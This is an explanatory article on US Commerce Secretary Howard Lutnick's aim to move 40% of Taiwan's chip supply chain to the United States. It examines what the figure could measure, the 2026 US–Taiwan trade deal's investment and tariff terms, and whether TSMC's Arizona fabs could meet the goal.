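# Howard Lutnick's goal of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States

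## What Lutnick said and what the 40% could measure

On 15 January 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to America, according to Kapoor's *US, Taiwan reach trade deal with lower tariffs* (Deutsche Welle, 2026). He gave this as the objective of a trade deal the two governments had just reached, in which Washington lowered its tariff on most Taiwanese goods and Taiwanese companies promised to invest in American plants. Other outlets worded the remark slightly differently. TrendForce's *Taiwan-U.S. Trade Deal Cuts Tariffs from 20% to 15%, Secures $250B Investment* (2026) gives "roughly 40%" of supply chain and production capacity, while Lee's *U.S.–Taiwan 'Semiconductor Big Deal'* (2026) mentions only the supply chain. AFP's *Taiwan says 'impossible' to move 40 percent chip capacity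 to US* (2026) uses "up to 40 percent", which would make the number a ceiling rather than a target.

Kapoor gives no deadline. According to a February 2026 CNBC report, which Vietnam Star reprinted, Lutnick wanted the shift to happen within President Donald Trump's current term. The term ends in January 2029, so he was allowing about three years.

Lutnick has given two reasons for the goal. In the January interview that Kapoor quotes, he gave self-sufficiency as the reason, saying the US would "bring it all over" until it could build its own semiconductors. In other appearances he has given the more usual explanation, that too much production sits close to China. In August 2025, he complained that 99% of leading-edge chips came from a place 80 miles from China and 9,500 miles from the US (Business Today, 2025). On 3 February 2026, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington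 think tank, he called it "illogical" to have all semiconductor manufacturing so near to China (Lutnick, 2026, *Keynote Address by Howard Lutnick, U.S. Secretary of Commerce*). Self-sufficiency would be measured by how much of its own consumption the US can make, and the location risk by how much of the world's output remains in Taiwan, whoever buys it.

### Taiwan's chip industry

Many companies that sell chips own no factories. Nvidia, the American designer of AI processors, sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which Morris Chang founded in 1987. Fortune (2024) described it as the only maker of Nvidia's AI training chips. A foundry's factories, or fabs, build circuits on silicon wafers. AI processors then need advanced packaging, which joins finished chips and memory into one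 unit. TSMC's best-known version is called CoWoS. Fabs and packaging plants depend on many smaller companies for chemicals, materials, equipment and testing. "Chip supply chain" covers all of this, from design onwards.

Taiwan is strongest in leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest manufacturing processes. The industry labels these processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and has gone from 4 to 3 to 2, with 1.4 still to come. The usual figure, given in a September 2025 CNBC report that Newsio reprinted, is that Taiwan "is said to" make over 90% of the world's advanced chips. Lutnick's figure of 99% is higher. Taiwan's share may have slipped a little since that report, because TSMC has begun production in Arizona. Lutnick said in February that the US was now making two million of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, up from none.

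The numbers are less precise for chips of every kind. *U.S. wants to move half its chip production needs stateside* (Nusca, 2025) credits Taiwanese producers with two-thirds of the world's semiconductors, a figure that probably fits the foundry business better than it fits all chips. The US makes around 10% of the world's chips, according to the Commerce Department figure in NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal*. The US International Trade Commission found in 2023 that Taiwan had made over 44% of the logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) that the US imported, according to Fox Business' *Trump says Taiwan is doubling the size of chipmaking plant in Arizona* (2026). So the US starts from roughly a tenth if all chips count, and from close to nothing if only the newest ones do, which is the starting point Lutnick nearly always uses.

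### Four ways to count to 40%

"40% of Taiwan's chips" can mean that existing Taiwanese capacity moves, with fabs closing or shrinking on the island and reopening in Arizona. It can mean that Taiwanese firms keep building in both places until 40% of their total capacity is in the US. It can mean that plants in the US make 40% of the chips that US buyers need. It can also cover the whole supply chain, including packaging plants, chemical makers and equipment suppliers as well as fabs.

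An example with hypothetical numbers shows how much these differ. Suppose Taiwan makes 100 units of chips a year, the US makes none, and US buyers need 60.

| What the 40% measures | US output | Taiwan's output | US share of combined output | US output as a share of US demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing capacity moved | 40 | 60 | 40% | 67% |
| US demand met by US plants | 24 | 100 | 19% | 40% |
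| Share of combined capacity, Taiwan stays at 100 | 67 | 100 | 40% | 111% |
| Share of combined capacity, Taiwan grows to 150 | 100 | 150 | 40% | 167% |

Taiwan loses existing units only in the first row, where it gives up 40 and keeps 60. American demand is 60 units, so meeting 40% of it takes 24, all of which can be new.

The combined share is much harder to reach, because each new American unit also enlarges the total. If Taiwan makes 100 units and the US makes *x*, then *x* / (100 + *x*) has to equal 0.4, which gives *x* ≈ 67. American output has to reach two-thirds of Taiwan's current output, so every fab that Taiwan adds at home raises the amount the US has to make. With Taiwan at 150, the US needs 100 units, as much as the whole island made at the start. In both combined-share rows, the US would make more than its own buyers need, so it would have to export the surplus or American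 demand would have to grow.

The choice of measure matters more than the percentage. Raising the target from 40% to 50% adds 6 units if it is a share of American demand (from 24 to 30), and 33 if it is a share of combined capacity and Taiwan stays at 100 (from 67 to 100).

The supply chain has no row in the table because it has no agreed unit. Counting companies, jobs, or the value added at each step would give different percentages. An average across the steps would also mislead, because self-sufficiency is limited by the weakest step. If American fabs produced those 24 units but only plants in Taiwan could package them, the US would meet 40% of its demand at the fab but none of its demand for finished AI processors. Lutnick seems to recognize this, since he also wants hundreds of smaller suppliers to move to giant industrial parks in the US, according to the CNBC report in Vietnam Star.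 TSMC's March 2025 expansion plan included two advanced packaging plants in Arizona alongside three new fabs.

Taipei's own published figures use the combined share. Economic Affairs Minister Kung Ming-hsin said when the deal came out that production capacity would split about 85–15 between Taiwan and the US by 2030 and 80–20 by 2036, as Kapoor reported. The American share in 2036 would be half of Lutnick's 40%, seven years after his deadline. In the example, though, an American share of 19% is enough to cover 40% of American demand. The example's 60 units of demand are invented, so it can't settle anything about the real industry, but it suggests that the two governments' figures differ partly because they are counting different things.

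### How the wording changed

Lutnick was using the 40% figure before the deal. In late September 2025 he told the US network NewsNation that he had proposed a "50-50" split to Taiwan, with each side producing half, and he argued that this was in Taiwan's own interest because it would help the US defend the island. In the same interview, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, he said the US was aiming for a 40% market share in chip and wafer production, perhaps 50%, to make the semiconductors America needs. Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary Pressures Taiwan* adds that he wanted to reach 40% by the end of Trump's term and thought it would take more than $500 billion of investment in the US.

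Journalists could not agree on what he had proposed:

- Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) took it as half of American demand, and so did Quartz.
- TaiwanPlus' *US Eyes Half of Taiwan's Chip Production* (2025) took it as the relocation of half of Taiwan's production.
- A TaiwanPlus broadcast on Dailymotion spoke of half of all the chips that Taiwanese companies make, which is the combined share.
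- Another of the channel's broadcasts on Dailymotion described a ratio, with one chip made in the US for every chip that the US imports from Taiwan.

American demand best fits Lutnick's words about the semiconductors America needs. Taiwan's Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the tariff talks, also read the proposal that way when she rejected it on 1 October, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips to Be Made* (2025). Still, "each side produces half" is not a statement about demand. An article from the technology site Tom's Hardware, preserved in 3DTested's *Washington's ambition for a 50/50 semiconductor deal with Taiwan*, rightly objected that the proposal "lacks a workable definition".

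The January 2026 version changed the base of the percentage, because the goal was now to "bring" 40% of Taiwan's own chip supply chain to the US. Taken literally, this means moving existing capacity, including the supply chain, which Cheng called impossible in February. But in the same interview Lutnick also made the remark about self-sufficiency, which fits American demand, and promised to "bring it all over", which doesn't fit any percentage. He didn't say whether new Taiwanese plants in the US would count towards the 40% if nothing closed in Taiwan. They would count under the combined share but not under the literal reading.

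Less than three weeks later, at the think tank, he gave his goal as "40 percent market share in leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing" by the time the administration leaves office. The Star's *Taiwan says 40% shift of chip capacity to US is 'impossible'* (2026), a Reuters report, prints this a few paragraphs from the January wording without distinguishing the two goals. A share of world manufacturing is close to the combined share, because Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge chips, but it also counts plants that have nothing to do with Taiwan, so the February goal could advance without any Taiwanese company taking part. Lutnick's example in the speech was a $100 billion memory fab that the American company Micron had just begun to build.

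"Leading-edge" is also hard to define because the newest process in 2026 will be an older one by January 2029. Taiwan requires TSMC's overseas plants to stay at least two generations behind its plants at home, so a strict definition could keep the American share near zero however many fabs Arizona has.

Trump then raised the number and loosened the wording. In June 2026 he said the US would have nearly 50% of the chip market "very soon", according to The Standard's *US will have nearly 50 percent of chip market very soon*. Later that month he said it would have half of the chip industry by the time he leaves office, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Will Have 50% Of Chip Industry*. On 1 July he told reporters that the US "could have 50% of the chip market" by then and currently had "nothing", as quoted in *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin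 and Chao, 2026). *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production* (Chen, Lien and colleagues) reported that he gave the figure as "40 to 50 to 60% of the chips" in a CNBC interview that month.

A share of "the chip market" could be a share of world production, of American purchases, or of sales. If it means sales by American companies, Nvidia's revenue counts wherever TSMC makes the chips, and no new fab is needed. World production is the most likely meaning because Trump was talking about factories. He also told CNBC that TSMC and others were "leaving Taiwan", which suggests relocation, although he was describing TSMC's expansion in Arizona.

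In an interview on 2 September 2026, Lutnick used 40% for both the share of Taiwan's chip production that would move to America and the US share of global production. Chen and Chi's *Lutnick* quotes him as saying, "Taiwan will bring 40% of their chip production to America." His goal for the supply chain had become a prediction about production. Kung, speaking in Taipei that week, instead said that Taiwan would remain the main production base while American capacity grew. Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reports that Lutnick also said the US had under 2% of global semiconductor production when Trump took office, was heading toward 40%, and could reach 50% by the end of the term. If this claim covers all chips, its 2% figure conflicts with the Commerce Department's own figure of around 10%. The claim makes sense only for leading-edge chips.

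Lutnick gave his most precise version of the goal on 4 December 2026, at the groundbreaking for a new fab on TSMC's Arizona site, the same day the company announced another $100 billion for the campus (Stimson, 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). The Independent paraphrased him as saying that when Trump took office, American plants made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used, and that the share would rise to 40% and then 50%. These percentages are shares of American demand for leading-edge chips only, which is close to what he had told NewsNation fourteen months earlier. The article gives no date for reaching either one. EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026), a less detailed source that dates the remark to 6 December, omits "cutting-edge" and so makes the claim about every chip the country uses. In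 the illustrative example, a goal of this kind would require the United States to make 24 units and then 30, while Taiwan kept making its 100.

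## The investment pledges and tariff terms of the deal

In September 2026 Lutnick said that the trade deal he had led called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to the US, Taipei Times reported. The published terms don't support his statement. The deal consists of two documents, and the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) signed both. These offices do the work of embassies, because the US and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations.

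### The memorandum and the trade agreement

AIT and TECRO signed a memorandum of understanding on investment and tariffs on 15 January 2026. The two governments did not release its text at the time (Thompson Hine, 2026), so most accounts rely on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* followed on 12 February and covers much more. In it, Taiwan agrees to accept cars built to American safety standards, align its export controls with those of the United States, and facilitate purchases of $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment between 2025 and 2029. Taiwan will also cut or remove 99% of its tariff barriers, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

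The 40% figure is an American aim for the deal rather than one of its terms. It does not appear in the Commerce fact sheet or in the agreement's articles on tariffs, investment or enforcement. Those articles also contain no dollar figure for chip investment. Article 6.1 obliges Taiwan to help its companies invest in American chip, AI and electronics plants, but Taiwan could do this without any particular amount of production moving.

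It is also doubtful how much of the investment pledge is binding. The companies that would invest signed neither document. Cheng said that the memorandum set no deadline for them and that the timing was up to the companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). The two American agencies also word the pledge differently. Commerce writes that Taiwanese companies "will make" the investments, while USTR writes that the memorandum "contemplates" them.

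The February agreement is worded more firmly, with "shall" in most of its clauses. But either side can withdraw on six months' notice, and Article 7.4 lets each impose more tariffs for reasons that include national security. A side that thinks the other has broken the agreement can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The enforcement article sets up no tribunal. Taiwan's main incentive to keep its investment pledge is the prospect of worse tariffs.

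### The $500 billion

Lutnick has described the deal as a $500 billion investment by Taiwan. Lu (2026) reported in *Taiwan says Lutnick's US$500B investment claim is misleading* that Premier Cho Jung-tai objected to that figure five days after the signing. Half of it is direct investment of at least $250 billion that Taiwanese companies are to make in American chip, energy and AI production. The other half is credit guarantees, in which the Taiwanese government promises to repay part of a bank's loan if the borrower defaults, but pays nothing if the loan is repaid.

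According to Taiwan Today's *EY details tariff negotiations with U.S* (2026), Cheng explained in January that banks would make the loans and the state would guarantee 50–60% of them. A reserve would back the guarantees at a leverage of 15 to 20 times, so the scheme would need $6.25–10 billion. These numbers only work if the loans total $250 billion. Guaranteeing 50% of that at 20 times leverage takes $6.25 billion, and guaranteeing 60% at 15 times takes $10 billion. The state would then be guaranteeing $125–150 billion, well short of the "at least $250 billion" in guarantees that Commerce announced. Hammond-Chambers notes in *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* that Cheng also treats the $250 billion as a ceiling, while Commerce treats it as a minimum.

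In a Facebook post that the fact-checking site Cofacts reproduces, the economist Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taipei research institute, compared Lutnick's sum to a house purchase. If a buyer puts down NT$5 million and borrows NT$10 million with a guarantee from their parents, the house costs NT$15 million. Saying it cost NT$25 million would count the NT$10 million twice, once as a loan and once as a guarantee.

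The comparison is a little unfair to Lutnick, because Taiwan intends the guarantees to support investment beyond the first $250 billion. If companies borrowed the full amount and spent it all on extra plants, the total would reach $500 billion. But they don't have to borrow, and the scheme has started small. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that it would take its first applications as early as July 2026, and a headline on CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) puts the first round of funding at $1.375 billion, from 15 banks. If that money is the reserve rather than the loans, it is 14–22% of the reserve Cheng said the full scheme needs. A Commerce Department release that NIST (2026) carried in July nevertheless calls the second $250 billion "additional Taiwan investment", without using the word "guarantee".

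It is unclear which investments count toward the first $250 billion. Lutnick included the $100 billion that TSMC had promised in March 2025, ten months before the deal, although the Commerce fact sheet specifies "new" investments. He seems to have meant that Taiwan had $150 billion to go. Hammond-Chambers attributes about two-thirds of the $250 billion to TSMC, which fits if all $165 billion of the company's earlier American pledges count. That would have left only $85 billion. TSMC has since announced another $100 billion twice, in July and on 4 December, so whether Taiwan has met the pledge now depends on which of the earlier pledges count.

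| TSMC pledges that count towards the $250 billion | At signing | After July 2026 | After 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those made after the deal | $0 | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Those, plus the $100 billion of March 2025 (Lutnick's method) | $100 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| All of TSMC's American pledges | $165 billion | $265 billion | $365 billion |

TSMC alone has covered the whole pledge by two of the three methods, though these are plans, not money spent. Other companies have promised far less. On 2 September Lutnick said he expected Taiwan to announce a further $20–30 billion the following week. Kung put the figure at $20 billion that day and said it came from a new assessment of which companies other than TSMC might invest more, according to Taipei Times. It is unclear whether the formal announcement followed. The $20 billion would be only 8% of the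 pledge, yet these companies would have to come to the United States for the supply chain to move along with the fabs.

The planned industrial parks are largely for smaller suppliers, such as chemical companies, that can't negotiate with an American state over land, water and power the way TSMC can. Under Article 6.1 of the February agreement, the two sides are to set up "one or more" science and industrial parks in the US for activities that include training and joint research. Taiwan is to ease approvals for its investors, and the American side is to work with local authorities on land, infrastructure and tax advantages. The article doesn't specify a site, size, budget or opening date.

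### The 15% rate

In return, the US lowered its reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. The new rate includes the ordinary duty that the US charges on imports from most countries (the most-favoured-nation rate). *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives the example of a product with an ordinary duty of 6.5%, to which the reciprocal tariff adds 8.5%. The old 20% was added on top of the ordinary duty, so the total on that product falls from 26.5% to 15%, a drop of 11.5 percentage points rather than five. Products with an ordinary duty of 15% or more are charged that duty and no reciprocal tariff, so the total can still exceed 15%.

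Cheng presented this as parity with Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the EU, whose exporters compete with Taiwan's and already had the same terms. The January terms set the reciprocal tariff at zero for generic drugs and their ingredients, aircraft components, and natural resources that the US lacks. The February agreement exempts 2,072 product categories from the reciprocal tariff, 261 of them agricultural, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Importers still pay the ordinary duty on exempt goods.

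### The chip quota and the threat behind it

Chips fall under a different law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which allows the president to tax imports on national security grounds. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the memorandum allows a Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the US to import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity free of Section 232 duty during the approved construction period, and up to 1.5 times after completion. Imports above the quota are taxed at a "lower preferential" rate, which the department's fact sheet does not specify. Taiwan was pushing for 15% in January, according to Hammond-Chambers, who also describes the 2.5 quota as covering materials and equipment for the American plants. Commerce describes the quota as covering chips, which is more likely to be right because Taiwanese officials have continued to discuss it that way.

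If the quota counts wafers, a company building a fab planned for 10,000 wafers a month can import 25,000 a month duty-free during construction. Once the fab is complete, the company can import only 15,000 duty-free, but the fab can make another 10,000 in the US, so American customers can still get 25,000 tariff-free wafers a month. New fabs take time to reach full output, though. If this one is running at half capacity when the quota drops, the tariff-free supply falls to 20,000 until production catches up.

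The multiples also yield the 40% figure. Suppose a company sells *S* wafers a month in the US and wants to pay no duty on any of them. With new American capacity *C*, it can supply *C* + 1.5*C* = 2.5*C* duty-free, so it needs *C* = *S* / 2.5 = 0.4*S*. It therefore avoids the tariff entirely once it can make 40% of its American sales in the US. The construction multiple gives the same result. The fact sheets and the agreement's investment article don't mention this connection, and it may be a coincidence. Still, the result fits the goal as Lutnick described it in December 2026, a share of American demand, much better than it fits moving 40% of everything Taiwan makes.

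A quota of this kind benefits a company only if it would otherwise owe a duty. Lutnick has threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chip companies that don't build in the US. To see how the threat and the quota work together, suppose that a company sells 30,000 wafers a month to American customers at $10,000 each (both figures are invented), that the full duty is 100%, and that the above-quota rate is the 15% Taiwan wants.

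| | Made in the US | Imported duty-free | Imported and taxed | Duty per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No American fab | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | $300 million |
| 10,000-wafer fab under construction | 0 | 25,000 | 5,000 | $7.5 million |
| Fab complete | 10,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | $7.5 million |

Companies get nearly all of the tariff saving once their plan is approved, years before the fab makes a wafer. This encourages them to commit early, but also to plan a large fab and build it slowly. Washington must approve the construction period, and would presumably use that power to prevent this.

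The size of the incentive depends on details the fact sheet doesn't specify. If the quota counts wafers of any kind, a company could build a fab for cheap older chips and use it to shield imports of leading-edge chips from tariffs. If the quota counts value, an Arizona fab running an older process would shield fewer of the newest chips. The table also overstates the pressure on the Taiwanese company, because importers pay the tariffs and an American customer with no other supplier might pay more.

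### What happened to the terms after January

Trump ordered one chip tariff in January, the day before AIT and TECRO signed the memorandum. It is a 25% Section 232 duty on a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the US, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X AI processors, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). Chips for American data centres, research, repairs and consumer electronics are exempt. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that are imported and then re-exported, and importers can't reclaim it when they re-export, according to the accounting firm EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026).

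The data centre exemption matters most to Taiwan because most AI processors end up in data centres. A US government review that could remove the exemption was due on 1 July, but the administration had not published the review by late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

On 20 February 2026, eight days after AIT and TECRO signed the trade agreement, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law Trump had used to impose the reciprocal tariffs gave him no authority to do so. The agreement defines Taiwan's 15% rate in terms of those tariffs, so the concession lost most of its meaning. Kelley Drye called such concessions "likely rendered moot" and asked whether the promises Taiwan had made in exchange would survive.

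Trump immediately replaced the reciprocal tariffs with a global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act. He announced a rate of 10% and then 15%, but the rate in practice was 10%, according to a timeline by Taiwan's central bank (2026). Section 122 tariffs last at most 150 days unless Congress extends them. When that period ended on 24 July, the administration imposed tariffs on 60 economies under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. These included a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Cheng said this rate was not final because it depended on a separate American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026).

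The ruling changed little for the chip terms, because they rest on Section 232. Cheng made this point in February and added that products open to Section 232 investigations made up 76% of Taiwan's exports to the US by value in 2024, Taiwan Today reported. In May the US put part of the memorandum into effect, cutting the duty on Taiwanese auto parts from 26.71% to 15% and on wooden furniture from 25% to 15%, backdated to 1 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) noted that the official notice did not mention semiconductors.

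The trade agreement takes effect the day after both sides confirm that they have completed their domestic procedures. In Taiwan these include a review by the legislature, where the opposition Kuomintang and Taiwan People's Party together hold a majority. The Kuomintang demanded the full text and an impact assessment, and Lutnick's 40% remark helped the opposition argue that the government was giving away industry in return for tariff relief. The cabinet planned to submit both the agreement and the memorandum, and Taiwan was to cut its tariffs on American goods only after the agreement was approved. It is unclear whether the legislature has approved either document. The US administration maintains that it does not need Congress's approval, but many members of Congress disagree.

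The broad chip tariff that would give the quota its value does not appear to have taken effect by early December 2026, so TSMC's two expansions since the deal came while the 100% tariff was still only a threat. In May Cheng asked Washington to settle each company's quota before imposing the tariff, and in June she said that until the quotas were settled, "the later the better", according to CNA. By August the administration was considering a tariff that could also cover servers, laptops and games consoles, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. This would reach the many chips that enter the US inside finished equipment. On 2 September Lutnick promised a "targeted" and "thoughtful" policy under which companies that produce in the US would pay nothing, according to Yonhap in The Korea Times (2026). Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor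 Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described the same plan as a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing.

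## Whether the goal can be met

Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, responded to Lutnick in a television interview that aired on 8 February 2026. She said she had told the American side "very clearly" that moving 40% of Taiwan's chip production was "impossible", according to Focus Taiwan's *Moving 40% of Taiwan chip production to U.S. 'impossible'* (2026). She argued mainly that Taiwan's share of advanced production, almost 90% by her count, comes from an ecosystem that took decades to develop and that nobody can relocate. She also said that Taiwanese companies expand abroad only after they have built a fab at home and confirmed that it can mass-produce, which would mean that new processes always reach Arizona after Taiwan.

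Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* also quotes Cheng as saying that "our overall capacity (in Taiwan) will only continue to grow," which would make any given share of combined capacity harder for the US to reach. But her "impossible" applies only to the literal reading of Lutnick's January remark, in which existing capacity moves. In the same interview, Cheng said Taiwan could expand in the US, and she didn't say how large the American share might become through new fabs alone. She was also speaking to a domestic audience, because the deal still had to go to Taiwan's opposition-controlled legislature.

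In July Economy Minister Kung Ming-hsin compared numbers of plants instead. TSMC had 16 under construction or planned in Taiwan, including CoWoS packaging plants, according to 中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), and Kung said the US would never build that many. At the time TSMC planned six fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona. Two weeks later it added at least four more fabs to that plan. Counting only four, Arizona would have 12 plants. One is already running, so the other 11 are about 41% of the 27 plants TSMC has still to open. This is a poor measure of Lutnick's goal, even though it exceeds 40%, because it leaves out every fab TSMC already runs in Taiwan and treats a packaging plant as equal to a fab.

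The economy ministry's forecast is more useful. Its 85–15 split for 2030 and 80–20 split for 2036 cover production at processes below 5 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026). Kung added that TSMC's plan to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan would raise the overseas share by only one or two percentage points. If Taiwan's capacity stayed as forecast, the US would need 2.7 times the capacity the ministry expects it to have in 2036 to reach a 40% share that year. To reach 40% in 2030, it would need 3.8 times the capacity expected for that year.

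The ministry made that forecast before TSMC's July expansion. In October Kung gave a less precise forecast, that Taiwan would keep about 70–80% of high-end capacity in 2035, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／川普要掌握台50%晶片產能 龔明鑫回應*. He may have been allowing for the extra Arizona fabs. Even at the low end of his range, the US and all other countries would share 30%.

### What TSMC is building in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Phoenix fab in May 2020, during Trump's first term, at a cost of $12 billion. By 2024 the plan had grown to three fabs and $65 billion. In March 2025 TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced at the White House that the company would invest another $100 billion in three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, for a total of $165 billion.

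The January 2026 deal did not immediately change that total. That month, TSMC moved the second fab's volume production up from 2028 to the second half of 2027, and it was already applying for a permit to build the fourth. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026), Wei announced another $100 billion for chipmaking and packaging in Arizona on 16 July. This raised the total to $265 billion.

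TSMC and the US government disagree about whether TSMC's pledge has risen since. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, Wei recalled his March 2025 pledge, said he had come to announce another $100 billion, and joked that every meeting with Trump cost him that much, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). Trump added the sum to the existing $265 billion, announced $365 billion, and wondered aloud about rounding it up to $400 billion. Lutnick twice said $265 billion in his own speech, then corrected himself after Trump whispered the new figure to him, according to 黃's *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (2026). Stimson and other journalists reported a new pledge.

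TSMC then told Taiwan's Central News Agency and the *Arizona Republic* that the total was still $265 billion. Wei had apparently announced the July money a second time. The Commerce Department nevertheless posted the $365 billion figure, and the White House used it too, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Breaks Ground on TSMC Arizona Expansion Tied to $365 Billion Plan* (2026). TSMC's figure is more trustworthy because TSMC would be spending the money. The company has therefore pledged $100 billion since the deal, not $200 billion, and it covers Taiwan's $250 billion pledge by itself only if all of its earlier American plans count.

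For the 40% goal, the dates matter more than the dollars.

| Arizona fab | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| 2 | 3 nm | Built, being equipped | Second half of 2027 |
| 3 | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Under construction | 2029 |
| 4 | Not announced | Under construction | Around 2030 |
| 5 | A14, according to Trump | Ground broken on 4 December | No public date |
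| 6 | Not announced | Planned | After 2030, according to TrendForce |
| 7–10 | 2 nm or newer | Planned | No public date |

TSMC will probably have two Arizona fabs in volume production when Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, or three if the third starts production in the first weeks of that year. Construction of the first fab began in 2021, and production began in late 2024. At the same pace, the fifth would start production in mid-2030. TSMC has given no date for the fifth fab, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

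Trump also said that the fifth fab would be the first anywhere to make 1.4-nanometre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026). This is almost certainly wrong, because TSMC plans to start 1.4-nanometre (A14) production in 2028, when the Arizona building will still be under construction, and Cheng has said that new processes must start in Taiwan.

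### How close each measure could come

If the goal means moving existing capacity, Cheng is right, and the share moved is likely to be near zero in both 2029 and 2036. Nobody plans such a move. TSMC has announced new fabs in both Arizona and Taiwan, and none of its American plans involve closing a Taiwanese fab.

The best estimate of the combined share at the end of Trump's term comes from the economist Lien Hsien-ming. He expected less than 15% of TSMC's advanced processes to be in the US by then, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026). Based on the building schedule, he thought the third fab was unlikely to reach mass production in time, and the fourth even less likely. He made this estimate in January, but the July expansion doesn't weaken it, because none of the fabs it added can open by January 2029.

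If all chips count, including the older kinds that go into cars and appliances, the share is much smaller. SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025) reports a March 2025 estimate by TrendForce that the US would have 6% of TSMC's total output by 2035, based on six fabs. If ten fabs produced in proportion and nothing else changed, the share would still be only about 10%.

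TSMC's own estimate is far higher because it covers only the newest chips. Wei said in July 2025 that about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once all six fabs were complete. The four fabs added since then are also for 2 nanometres and below, so their effect on that share can be roughly estimated. If every fab is the same size and the first two are excluded because they make older chips, four fabs make up 30% of the total and Taiwan has the equivalent of 9.3 fabs.

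| Taiwan's capacity at 2 nm and below | Taiwan, in Arizona-size fabs | Arizona share with 8 fabs |
|---|---|---|
| As implied by Wei's 2025 estimate | 9.3 | 46% |
| 29% higher | 12 | 40% |
| Twice as high | 18.7 | 30% |

A 40% share of TSMC's newest capacity is conceivable at some point in the 2030s. TSMC would have to finish four fabs that have no dates and add little capacity in Taiwan beyond what it planned in 2025. The second condition looks unlikely. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, said in May 2026 that the company had accelerated its expansion to meet demand, according to Taipei Times, and much of that expansion is in Taiwan. The ministry's 20% figure for 2036 is lower partly because it includes 3- and 4-nanometre chips, which Taiwan already has a lot of capacity to make.

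Lutnick's February 2026 goal was a 40% share of leading-edge manufacturing, which would also count US plants owned by Intel, Samsung and others. The most optimistic independent forecast for this measure is TrendForce's, which gives the US about 28% of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia. Evertiq's *US to hold over 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030* (2025) reported that TrendForce's March 2025 forecast was 22%. A 28% share would be a large increase from almost nothing, but it is 12 points short of the goal and a year late. TrendForce's "advanced" is also probably broader than Lutnick's "leading-edge". TrendForce put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at 71% in 2021, well below the 90% usually quoted for the newest chips, so its category must include some older processes.

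The goal is easiest to meet if the 40% is a share of American demand, the measure Lutnick used in December. There is no good public forecast of that share, but a forecast of American plants' share of production gives a rough test. If American plants make 15% of the output and sell all their chips to American buyers, they meet 40% of American demand as long as those buyers need no more than 37.5% of the output (15 ÷ 0.4). That limit rises to 50% if the plants make 20% of the output, and to 70% with TrendForce's figure of 28%.

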